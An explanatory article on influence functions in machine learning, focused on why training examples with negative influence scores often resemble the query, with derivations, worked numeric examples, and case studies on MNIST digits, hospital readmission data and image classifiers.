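# Negatively influential training examples: what they are, why they resemble the query, and how far they can be trusted

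## What a negative influence score means

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that its outputs fit the training examples as closely as possible. For a given output of the trained model, influence functions estimate how much more or less likely that output would become if a particular training example counted slightly more in training. The technique comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used it to study how much a single unusual observation could change an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters.

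A training example with a negative influence score is estimated to have made the output less likely. When examples are ranked by score, people usually look at those at the top, which are estimated to have made the output more likely. The negative examples at the bottom often look closely related to the output as well. Whether this is surprising depends on what the score measures.

### Examples, losses, gradients and queries

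A training example pairs an input with the output the model should produce, such as a photograph with the label "dog". For a language model, the example is a passage of text, and the correct output at each point is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For models that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss.

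Each example also has a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter. It gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Training steps move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The query is the output under study together with the input that led to it. For example, Grosse and colleagues use a query that pairs the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". The output in a query need not be correct. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) allows any possible label, so one can also look for the examples that pushed a model towards a mistake.

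### Deriving the formula

The argument below comes from Koh and Liang, and *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) repeats it almost line for line. Both use a Taylor expansion, while the version here differentiates directly, which is equivalent.

Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. The average loss is

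$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Assume that $R$ is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, $\theta^\star$, and that training has found it. Now take one example, $z_m$, and add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to it. The best parameters shift a little, to

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta).$$

At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

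$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that one can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse rescales the step so that the parameters move very little in sharply curved directions, where moving would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, and further in flat ones.

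That gives the change in the parameters. To get the change in the query, let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the query's answer and apply the chain rule:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The score is the negative of the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Adding another copy of $z_m$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, so the estimated change in log-probability is the score divided by $N$. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, which reverses the sign of the estimated change.

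### What makes it negative

The minus sign is easy to trip over. The log-probability of the answer is minus the loss on the query, $z_q$, so $\nabla f = -\nabla L(z_q)$ and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\text{score} \propto \nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m).$$

Without $H^{-1}$, the influence score is a dot product of two loss gradients, one for the training example and one for the query. It is positive when the gradients point in roughly the same direction, so a step that improves the fit to the training example also makes the query's answer likelier. It is zero when they are at right angles, which tends to happen when the two examples are unrelated. It is negative when they oppose each other, for instance when two near-identical inputs have different labels. A sizeable negative score therefore requires gradients that overlap substantially and have opposite signs where they overlap.

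The inverse Hessian can overturn that first impression, so looking at two examples, or even at their raw gradients, is not enough to determine the sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the training gradient is $(0.5, 1)$. Their plain dot product is $+0.5$. If the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it, the loss is steep when both parameters rise together and flat when one rises as the other falls. With $H^{-1}$ in the middle, the product becomes about $-0.83$. This happens because the two gradients agree along the steep direction, which the inverse Hessian shrinks, and disagree along the flat one, which it magnifies.

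If the training example is identical to the query, the score is $\nabla L^\top H^{-1} \nabla L$, which cannot be negative when the bowl assumption holds. This quantity is usually called self-influence, and *DIPBox* (2026), a framework for tracking regenerated datasets, uses it.

### How big is a score of −0.1?

The score is a change in log-probability, so its exponential is a multiplier on the probability. A score of $-0.1$ multiplies the probability of the answer by $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.905, so an answer at 20% drops to roughly 18%. A score of $-1$ would multiply it by 0.37, and a score of $-0.01$ by 0.99.

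For example, suppose a model of a coin has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Trained on ten flips, seven heads and three tails, it settles at $p = 0.7$. The gradient for a flip is the predicted probability of heads minus the correct value (1 for heads, 0 for tails), so it is $-0.3$ for each head and $+0.7$ for each tail. The Hessian is $p(1-p) = 0.21$.

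When the query is "heads", the formula gives $(-0.3)(0.7)/0.21 = -1$ for a tail, and dividing by the ten flips gives a score of $-0.1$. The score for a head is about $+0.043$. The formula therefore predicts that one more tail would lower the probability of heads from 0.7 to 0.633. Refitting the model on eleven flips, seven of them heads, gives 0.636. The prediction is slightly off, as expected of a linear approximation, but close enough to be useful.

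With ten data points, one flip matters a lot. In language models, the effect of one passage is usually far smaller. Grosse and colleagues found that values above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for the eight queries whose distributions they plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the answers must have drawn on many sequences together. They chose to study only positively influential sequences, but the same computation also scores the negative ones. It multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once and then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient, so one pass over the data produces both ends of the ranking.

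### Rival names and opposite signs

Negatively influential examples have several names. Koh and Liang call training points helpful or harmful. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced a related method called TracIn, calls examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same terms in its work on image generators. A third pair, "excitatory" and "inhibitory", goes back to a 2018 paper by Yeh and colleagues. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat opponents and inhibitory examples as the same thing.

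The signs are easier to confuse than the names. Grosse and colleagues measure influence on the query's log-probability, so a positive score marks an example that makes the answer more likely. Koh and Liang measure influence on the query's loss, which rises as the probability falls, so their formula gives the same number with the opposite sign, and a positive score marks a harmful example. However, several of their plots and their case study of hospital patients show the negated score, where a positive score marks a helpful one.

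Both sign conventions are still in use. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) treats positive scores as harmful and negative ones as helpful. *ZOIF* (2026), a method for selecting language-model training data, also treats the lowest scores as the most beneficial. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), by contrast, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so positive scores are helpful. A reader who doesn't check which definition a paper uses can easily mistake its most helpful examples for its most harmful ones.

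From here on, a positive score means that the training example raises the probability of the query's answer, and a negative score means that it lowers it, even where the original paper used the opposite sign.

### Negative for which query?

An influence score belongs to a pair, one training example and one query, so a negative score doesn't show that something is wrong with the example, though the word "harmful" suggests otherwise. In the coin model, the three tails score $-0.1$ against the query "heads", but they are accurate records of what the coin did. If the query changes to "tails" and the data stay the same, each head scores $-0.1$ and each tail about $+0.23$.

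When a model's answer is wrong, a negatively influential example may be one that a developer would want more of. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". An accurate encyclopedia entry on Canberra could well have a negative influence score for that completion, because training on it makes "Sydney" less likely.

To argue that an example is bad for a model in general, one has to add up its scores over many queries with answers known to be right. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this works for most methods, because the scores are additive across queries. Even the standard search for mislabelled data does not rely on negative scores for particular queries. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of a spam dataset, then tried to find the flipped labels by ranking the emails by each one's influence on itself, which is never negative.

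### Why negative scores have to exist

Under the assumptions of the derivation, negative scores are unavoidable. At the lowest point of $R$ the average gradient is zero, so the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. *DIPBox* describes this as the standard implication of a stationary point, a point where the slope vanishes. Now add up the scores of all the training examples for any one query:

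$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i) = \nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i) = 0.$$

The influence scores sum to zero. Unless every score is exactly zero, some are negative, and the negative scores have the same total magnitude as the positive ones. In the coin example, seven heads at about $+0.043$ each and three tails at $-0.1$ each sum to zero.

Giving every training example the same extra weight multiplies the whole objective by a constant, so the same parameters still minimize it and no prediction changes. Since the scores estimate the effect of extra weight, they must sum to zero.

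The argument does not determine how many examples are negative, because a few strong opponents can balance many weak proponents, or the other way round. It also does not explain why the strongly negative examples resemble the query, since millions of unrelated passages with tiny negative scores would satisfy the sum just as well. That explanation has to come from the gradients.

The sum of influence scores covers the entire training set, but Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their pretraining corpus, so the scores they computed did not have to cancel. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They warn in a footnote that if many sequences push the probability in random directions and largely cancel out, a total that counts only the positive scores overstates what those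 sequences contribute.

Regularisation also breaks the equality, because it adds a penalty on large parameters to the training objective. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) writes this penalty as a separate term, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, beside the losses on the examples. At the optimum the slopes of the losses and the penalty cancel, so the training gradients alone no longer sum to zero. If a penalty pulls the coin model from 0.70 back to 0.65, the gradients become $-0.35$ for each head and $+0.65$ for each tail. They add up to $-0.5$, and the penalty's gradient of $+0.5$ cancels this. For the query "heads" the ten scores now sum to about $+0.057$. Extra weight on all ten flips now has an effect, since it weakens the penalty relative to the data and moves the estimate back towards 0.70.

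Koh and Liang avoid the issue by including the penalty in each example's loss. The sum is then zero again, but deleting an example also deletes its share of the penalty.

Unfinished training has a similar effect. If training stops while the average loss still has a slope, the gradients add up to that slope. Koh and Liang consider giving an example extra weight at such a point and then taking a Newton step, a jump to the lowest point of the bowl that matches the local slope and curvature. They show that the resulting change in the parameters has two parts. One comes from the leftover slope and is the same for every example. The influence formula tracks the other, which depends on the example.

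When training stops early, the positive and negative scores no longer have to cancel, and their sum estimates how much the query's log-probability would change if training ran to the end. If the coin model stops at 0.65 with no penalty, the tails still score $-0.1$ each, but the scores for "heads" add up to about $+0.077$. The true rise in log-probability, as the probability of heads goes from 0.65 to 0.70, is 0.074. Positive scores therefore outweigh negative ones for queries that further training would improve, and the reverse is true for queries it would damage.

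Exact cancellation also depends on the kind of score. Scores still cancel if one replaces $H^{-1}$ with any other fixed matrix, because only the sum of the gradients matters. They no longer cancel if one divides each score by the size of that example's gradient, as some rankings do, although each score keeps its sign. TracIn scores each example by the drop in the query's loss at the training steps that used it, so in the idealised version the scores add up to the total reduction in the query's loss over training. That total is normally well above zero, so TracIn can have opponents but doesn't have to.

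### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumed that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that the model has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition. They often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well and $H$ may have no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save money or to avoid overfitting (fitting noise in the training data).

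The quantity that influence functions were meant to estimate is the result of leave-one-out retraining. One trains the model again without example $z_m$ and compares the loss on the query:

$$L(z_q;\, \theta_{\text{without } z_m}) - L(z_q;\, \theta_{\text{with } z_m}).$$

A negative value means that removing the example from the training set makes the query's answer more likely. The definition is simple, but applying it to all $N$ examples in a training set takes $N+1$ training runs. Modern training is also random, so two runs on identical data can give different results for the same query. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that separating the effect of one deletion from that noise therefore takes many runs per example.

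For logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with a penalty, the influence formula closely matches leave-one-out retraining, but for many neural networks it matches poorly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this mismatch to three differences between the two procedures. Retraining usually starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the trained model. In practice, people add a damping term to the formula to make the matrix invertible, and this also keeps the parameters near their current values. Finally, retraining a model that never reached its optimum also trains it further, so much of the change has nothing to do with the missing example. Errors in the approximation itself were much smaller for most networks.

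Bae and colleagues therefore described the quantity that the formula does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, with $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the end of training and $h(\theta, x_i)$ for the model's output on input $x_i$, it is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

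The first term uses a Bregman divergence, $D_i$, to measure how far the model's output on a training input has moved from its old output. For common losses, this amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The second term puts the extra weight on $z_m$, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values. The first and third terms are already at their minimum at $\theta^s$, so without the second term the current model is optimal by construction, even if training stopped early, and only the reweighted example can move it.

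Differentiating this objective gives the old formula with $H$ replaced by $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and $\lambda I$ is the damping. The matrix $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. The training gradients are unchanged, so the PBRF does not restore the zero sum in a half-trained network.

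A figure in Bae and colleagues' paper shows how much an influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining. They take a partly trained classifier that separates two groups of points and remove one point near a corner. The influence estimate changes the decision boundary only near that corner. Retraining from the current parameters without the point changes the whole boundary, because the model continues to fit all the other points. Bae and colleagues consider this wider change a nuisance for anyone trying to understand a single example, so they argue that the influence estimate can be more useful than retraining.

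For a neural network, a score of $-0.1$ means that if the current model fitted this example slightly better, while its other outputs and its parameters stayed close to their current values, the query's answer would become about 10% less likely. But a model trained from scratch without the example might give the answer a higher, lower or similar probability.

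## Handwritten digits and hospital patients: similar inputs with different labels

Some scores are negative because the scores sum to zero, but the large negative ones go to examples that resemble the query because of the gradients. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose gradient splits into a part that depends on the label and a part that depends on the input.

### Residual times similarity

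Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input (the brightness of a pixel, say) by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total into a probability $p$ that the label is 1 rather than 0. When the label $y$ is 1 the loss is $-\log p$, and when it is 0 the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. In both cases the loss changes with the total at the rate $p - y$, and the total changes with each weight at a rate equal to the feature. The chain rule then gives

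$$\nabla L = (p-y)\,x.$$

The factor $p-y$ is the residual. It lies between $-1$ and 0 for an example with label 1, and between 0 and 1 for an example with label 0. A residual near zero means the model already fits the example.

Putting this gradient into the influence formula for a query $q$ and a training example $m$ gives

$$\text{score} = (p_q-y_q)\,(p_m-y_m)\;x_q^\top H^{-1} x_m.$$

So the score is the product of the query's residual, the training example's residual, and the similarity of their features after rescaling by the inverse Hessian. The coin model was the simplest case, with a single feature that was always 1, residuals of $-0.3$ and $+0.7$, and a rescaled similarity of $1/0.21$.

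If the rescaled similarity is positive, the sign of the score depends only on the labels. Two examples with the same label have residuals of the same sign, so the score is positive. If the labels differ, the residuals have opposite signs and the score is negative. The size of the score depends on the similarity and on how badly the model fits the two examples.

In this example, a classifier decides whether a digit is a 4. We set the Hessian to the identity matrix for now, so the similarity is a plain dot product. The query is a 4, and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.8, so the query's residual is $-0.2$. The numbers below are invented.

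- A 9 with a nearly closed top looks a lot like the query (similarity 0.9), and the model gives it a 0.3 chance of being a 4. Its score is $(-0.2)(0.3)(0.9) = -0.054$.
- A messy 4 is just as similar to the query, and the model gives it 0.7, so its residual is $-0.3$. Its score is $+0.054$.
- A clear 0 has a similarity of 0.05 and a residual of 0.01. Its score is about $-0.0001$.

The 0 and the 9 are both labeled "not 4", but the 9's score is negative and more than 500 times as large in magnitude. The 9 and the messy 4 are at opposite ends of the ranking, equally far from zero. A neatly written 4 with a similarity of 0.9 and a residual of $-0.01$ would score only $+0.0018$, because the model already fits it almost perfectly. The two ends of the ranking therefore hold images that resemble the query and that the model fits poorly, while the middle holds images that are unrelated or already well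 fitted.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second-order term to the influence of a group of examples, to account for how they work together. In logistic regression, the term for each pair of training examples is again the product of their residuals times a similarity, but with a different matrix in the middle. Two similar examples with the same label partly duplicate each other, so adding both helps less than their separate scores suggest. Two similar examples with different labels help the classifier more than their separate scores suggest, because together they show where the boundary between the classes runs.

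### More than two classes, and more than one layer

With ten digits, the model has one set of weights per class and each example has ten residuals, one for each class. If the Hessian is again the identity, the score is the dot product of the two lists of residuals times the similarity of the features. When the query has label $c$ and the training example has a different label $d$, the product of the residuals works out as

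$$p_q \cdot p_m \;-\; p_m(c) \;-\; p_q(d).$$

The last two terms make the product negative. They are the probability the model gives the query's label on the training example, and the probability it gives the training example's label on the query. Suppose the model gives the query 0.8 for "4" and 0.15 for "9", and gives a training 9 a probability of 0.7 for "9" and 0.25 for "4", with the remaining 0.05 in each case spread evenly over the other eight digits. The product is about $-0.095$. If the training example is instead a 7, with 0.7 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and the rest spread the same way, the product is about $-0.0004$. So the strongest opponents of a 4 are likely to come from the class the model confuses with 4s, even before accounting for feature similarity.

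With more than two classes, a similar training example with a different label can have a positive score. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 for both a query 4 and a training 9, the first term in the formula is 0.81 and outweighs the other two, so the score is positive. Extra weight on the 9 teaches the model not to call such shapes 7s, which also improves its prediction on the 4.

A deep network is not linear in its parameters, but its last layer is usually a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. For influence methods that use only the last layer, the similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' final activations, as *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) shows for TracIn. When the gradient covers all the layers, the chain rule still splits it into a residual and a factor that describes how the network's outputs change with its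 parameters. The similarity then compares that factor for the two inputs.

In either case, the similarity is between the network's internal representations of the inputs, which may not match what a person sees. *First is Better Than Last* reports that for text the match in the last layer is poor. Its last-layer rankings failed to find influential sentences, and replacing the last-layer similarity with a simple word-overlap measure worked better.

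### A 4 that opposes a 4

So far we have assumed the Hessian is the identity. Using the actual Hessian can reverse the sign of the influence, as it did for the two gradients in the earlier two-parameter example. This can also happen with two digits that have the same label.

Suppose the classifier has only two features, the lengths of a digit's left and right strokes, and that long left strokes usually come with long right ones. The Hessian might then be

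$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query is a 4 with features $(1, 0.5)$, and the training example is another 4 with features $(0.5, 1)$. The training 4 opposes the query, even though their dot product is 1.0 and it should support the query on the earlier reasoning. This is because $x_q^\top H^{-1} x_m$ is about $-0.66$, which gives a score of about $-0.04$ with residuals of $-0.2$ and $-0.3$.

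Both digits have fairly long strokes. This shared feature is the steep direction, and its contribution shrinks from 1.125 to about 0.59. The digits differ in which stroke is longer, which is the flat direction, and that contribution grows tenfold, from $-0.125$ to $-1.25$. Upweighting the training 4 also raises the model's weight on the right stroke and lowers its weight on the left one. This makes the prediction for the query worse, because its left stroke is long.

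Koh and Liang found this in real data when they trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and picked a 7 as the query. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. This was inevitable because pixel brightness is never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful images were 7s. They show one that is clearly a 7, but drawn so differently from the query that training on it makes the model less likely to classify the query as a 7.

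This cannot happen under certain conditions. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023) contains a theorem that the sign of the influence depends only on whether the labels match, provided that the inverse Hessian has "almost positive elements". In the stroke example, the off-diagonal elements of $H^{-1}$ are about $-4.7$, so the theorem does not apply. The condition is also hard to meet for data like MNIST. When all the features are non-negative, so are all the entries of $H$, and the inverse of such a matrix always has some negative entries unless $H$ is diagonal. For $H$ to be diagonal, no two features could ever be active in the same example, but neighbouring pixels often are. The theorem allows some deviation from strict positivity, but the rule "same label helps, different label harms" is best treated as a strong tendency.

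### Why badly fitted examples crowd the ranking

A training example's residual is a factor in its score for every query. Suppose the training set of the "4 or not 4" classifier, with the identity as its Hessian, also contains a 3 mislabelled as a 4. The model gives this 3 a 0.01 chance of being a 4, so its residual is $-0.99$. Its similarity to the query is only 0.35, but its score is $+0.069$, higher than that of the messy 4 that looks almost the same as the query. It would also rank high for many other 4s.

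Outliers rightly get high influence scores, because they can dominate a model's parameters. Koh and Liang give this as one reason why influence is a better guide to the effect of training than plain similarity. When they dropped the training residual from the formula, it overestimated the influence of many well-fitted images. But a list of outliers that would be much the same for the next query does little to explain why the model gave a particular answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports this problem, as the top-scoring training images were often mislabelled or atypical.

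The usual remedy is gradient normalisation, which divides out the size of the training gradient. Researchers have done this in several ways.

- Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, divide each score by the length of the parameter change that the training example causes, $\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)\|$. This favours examples whose effect is specific to the query over examples that move the whole model.
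- *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) replaces every gradient in the formula, the query's included, with a vector of length one that points the same way. This is cheaper than *RelatIF*, which needs an extra product with the inverse Hessian, and it works for other influence methods too.
- Gradient cosine drops the Hessian altogether and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. As the damping in *RelatIF* grows, its ranking approaches this one.

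Suppose all the feature vectors in the invented example have length one. Normalising the training gradient then removes the size of the residual and keeps its sign. The messy 4 rises to $+0.18$ and the mislabelled 3 stays at $+0.07$, which reverses their order. The 9 goes to $-0.18$.

Normalisation also means that the score no longer estimates the effect of giving the training example more weight. That effect may well be larger for a mislabelled image than for a look-alike.

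The other extreme also causes a problem, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. Examples that the model predicts with confidence have small gradients, so every gradient-based method gives them small influence scores. These scores are misleading when many similar examples support one another. If an attacker plants a hundred near-identical poisoned images, the model learns to fit them all, so each has a small residual and gets a small score, though together they may determine the prediction.

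*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows the extreme case with a curve fitted through a few points. The curve passes exactly through a training point close to the query. Deleting that point leaves the curve unchanged, so the point's influence on the query is zero. Yang and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Zero is the correct effect of removing that one point, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of the neighbouring points, which readers of a ranking often want to know.

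### What turned up on MNIST

The derivation predicts that training examples that resemble the query but have a different label should be among the most negatively influential. Several groups have examined the images with the most negative influence, mostly on MNIST, where anyone can judge whether two digits look alike.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster way to approximate the inverse Hessian and tested it on a 10% sample of MNIST in which 20% of the images had been randomly relabelled. The researchers trained a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters, which reached 94.8% accuracy on the true test labels. They then found the top proponents and opponents of individual test images, with and without gradient normalisation.

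For a correctly labelled 5, all the opponents were 5s with wrong labels. These images share the query's features but push the model towards another label, so they are close to the purest opponents possible. Nearly all the proponents were correctly labelled 5s. With normalisation, the top three were 5s in similar handwriting. Without it, the fifth proponent was a 3 labelled as a 5, like the one in the invented example.

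Schioppa and colleagues also used a mislabelled query, a 4 labelled "9". Its proponents were 4s mislabelled as 9s, except that without normalisation the fifth was a 4 labelled "8". Its opponents were correctly labelled 4s or 9s mislabelled as 4s, depending on whether the scores were normalised. The paper describes both sets as "without normalization", but its explanation, that unnormalised scores favour larger gradients, fits only the mislabelled 9s. With normalisation, the strongest opponents of the wrong label "9" were therefore the correctly labelled 4s.

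Planting wrong labels almost guarantees negatively influential examples that look like the query. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small network on 5,000 ordinary MNIST images and chose as their query a 4 that looks like a 9. They compared four methods, including plain influence functions and their own method, integrated influence. Integrated influence replaces the training labels with the predictions of a model that has partly unlearned the query, then moves the labels back to their true values in small steps and adds up the influence along the way.

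The top eight opponents under integrated influence were all 9s that resembled a 4. Plain influence functions gave a more mixed set, in which several opponents were other digits. This is roughly what one would expect, because plain influence functions give high-loss examples more weight, but with a single query it could also be chance.

In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 5,000 models on random subsets of the data and checked how well the summed scores ranked the models' real losses on test images. This measure is called the linear datamodeling score, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance. Influence functions scored 0.10 and integrated influence 0.16. A method can therefore return opponents that look convincing to a person while its scores predict the results of retraining only slightly better than chance, so a convincing look is weak evidence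 that the scores are right.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* provides a different and firmer kind of evidence, because its researchers knew which labels were wrong. They kept only the 4s and 9s of MNIST, just under 12,000 training images, and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on this data and computed influence scores for the test images it got wrong, using each image's true label as the query's answer.

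For one such image, a 9 that the network classified as a 4, the ten most negative training examples were all 9s relabelled as 4s. Only about 17% of the images labelled "4" were relabelled, so this is very unlikely to be luck. The ten most positive examples were all correctly labelled 9s. When the scores were averaged over all the misclassified test images, a cutoff of $-0.5$ caught almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the others.

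The study also includes a 4 from the full, uncorrupted MNIST that the network classified as a 2. Of the ten training images that most influenced this prediction, six were 2s with similar strokes and negative scores, and the 4s on the list had positive scores. This fits the ten-class formula, in which the strongest opponents come from the class that the model confuses with the query's class.

Two features of the design may have made the results cleaner. The queries were images that the bad labels had helped to push over the boundary, and picking them out requires knowing their true labels. The researchers also kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores correlations between parameters. Those correlations made one 4 oppose another in the stroke example, so this kind of same-label opponent could not appear.

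The method did much less well on chest X-rays. The researchers took CheXpert, a large public set of these images, and changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. They used a deeper network and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. Relabelled scans still tended to have more negative scores, but many correctly labelled scans did too. For the test scan they show, three of the ten most negative training examples were relabelled. The researchers call this significant because only 20% of the training samples had wrong labels, but at that rate chance alone would produce three or more out of ten about one time in three. The rate would be lower if only positive labels were changed, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but one scan is too little evidence to rule it out.

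Similarly, in an informal experiment with a small network on MNIST, the most influential digits tended to be sloppier than average and somewhat resembled the query, but not all of them had its label. The formula predicts that sloppy digits will be influential because their residuals are large.

Large residuals can also disappear as training continues. Schioppa and colleagues tested how well an example's influence on itself picks out mislabelled images. After 10 epochs (passes through the data), a mislabelled image outranked a correctly labelled one 98% of the time. When they trained the same network for 100 epochs, the figure fell to 76% without a penalty on large weights and 92% with one. The unpenalised network had overfitted and had probably memorised the wrong labels, so those images no longer had large residuals and no longer stood out. Their negative scores for other queries would shrink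 too, so how strongly a mislabelled look-alike seems to oppose a query depends partly on when training stopped.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

Resemblance is easy to see in handwritten digits, but the formula also applies to a table of patient records. Koh and Liang used such a table to test whether influence functions could find the known cause of a model's mistakes.

The data covered 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each described by 127 features such as age group, length of stay and test results. A logistic regression was trained to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not. That left four children in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted, and the resulting model misclassified many of the children in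 the test set.

They first checked the model's weights. The weight on the feature that marks a patient as a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. They then picked one of the misclassified children at random and computed the influence of every training patient on the correct answer.

Each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The one who had not returned to hospital had a strongly positive score. The three who had returned had strongly negative scores, because they shared the query's most unusual feature but had the opposite label. Koh and Liang also computed how the query's loss would respond to small changes in the features of those four records, and the child marker accounted for much of the effect.

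The rescaled similarity explains why four patients out of 20,000 could matter so much. Only those four records have the child marker, so changing its weight barely affects the total loss, and the inverse Hessian magnifies that direction. If the model is close to undecided on each patient, the Hessian entry is about 0.125 for a feature that half the patients share and about 0.00005 for the child marker. A penalty on the weights would add the same constant to both entries and reduce the ratio between them, but the loss would still be far less sensitive to the marker's weight.

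The sizes of the four scores also suggest how strongly the model predicted that a child would return. If the children were about equally similar to the query, their scores would differ only through their residuals, which are $p$ for the child who did not return and $p-1$ for each of the others. All four scores were between 30 and 40 in size, so the larger residual would be at most about a third larger than the smaller, which puts $p$ below roughly 0.57. The model would then have given a child only a slightly better than even chance of returning, which was enough to misclassify many of them. This is also consistent with the modest weight on the child marker.

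The records of the three children with negative scores were accurate. The error arose because Koh and Liang had removed twenty other records from the training set. A ranking of that set cannot list the removed records.

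## Animal photographs: look-alikes at both ends of the ranking

Two photographs of the same animal can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel overlap is a poor guide to which photographs a classifier treats as alike. Several studies of photographs hold a deep network's earlier layers fixed and examine only the final layer. This layer works like the digit classifier, but it computes each class's total from the network's features instead of pixels.

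### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a class's total is a weighted sum of the query's similarities to all the training images. The theorem needs a training objective that includes a penalty on the final layer's weights, $\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$, and training must have reached a stationary point. Write $f_i$ for the features of training image $i$, $f_t$ for those of the query, $\Theta_j$ for the final layer's weights for class $j$, and $s_{ij}$ for the total that class $j$ gets on image $i$. At a stationary point the slope with respect to $\Theta_j$ is zero:

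$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}\, f_i + 2\lambda\,\Theta_j = 0.$$

Solving for $\Theta_j$ and multiplying by the query's features gives

$$\Theta_j^\top f_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f_i^\top f_t, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}.$$

Each term in the sum is a representer value. Training images with positive values are excitatory and those with negative values are inhibitory. Without the penalty, $\lambda$ would be zero and the first equation would not determine $\Theta_j$.

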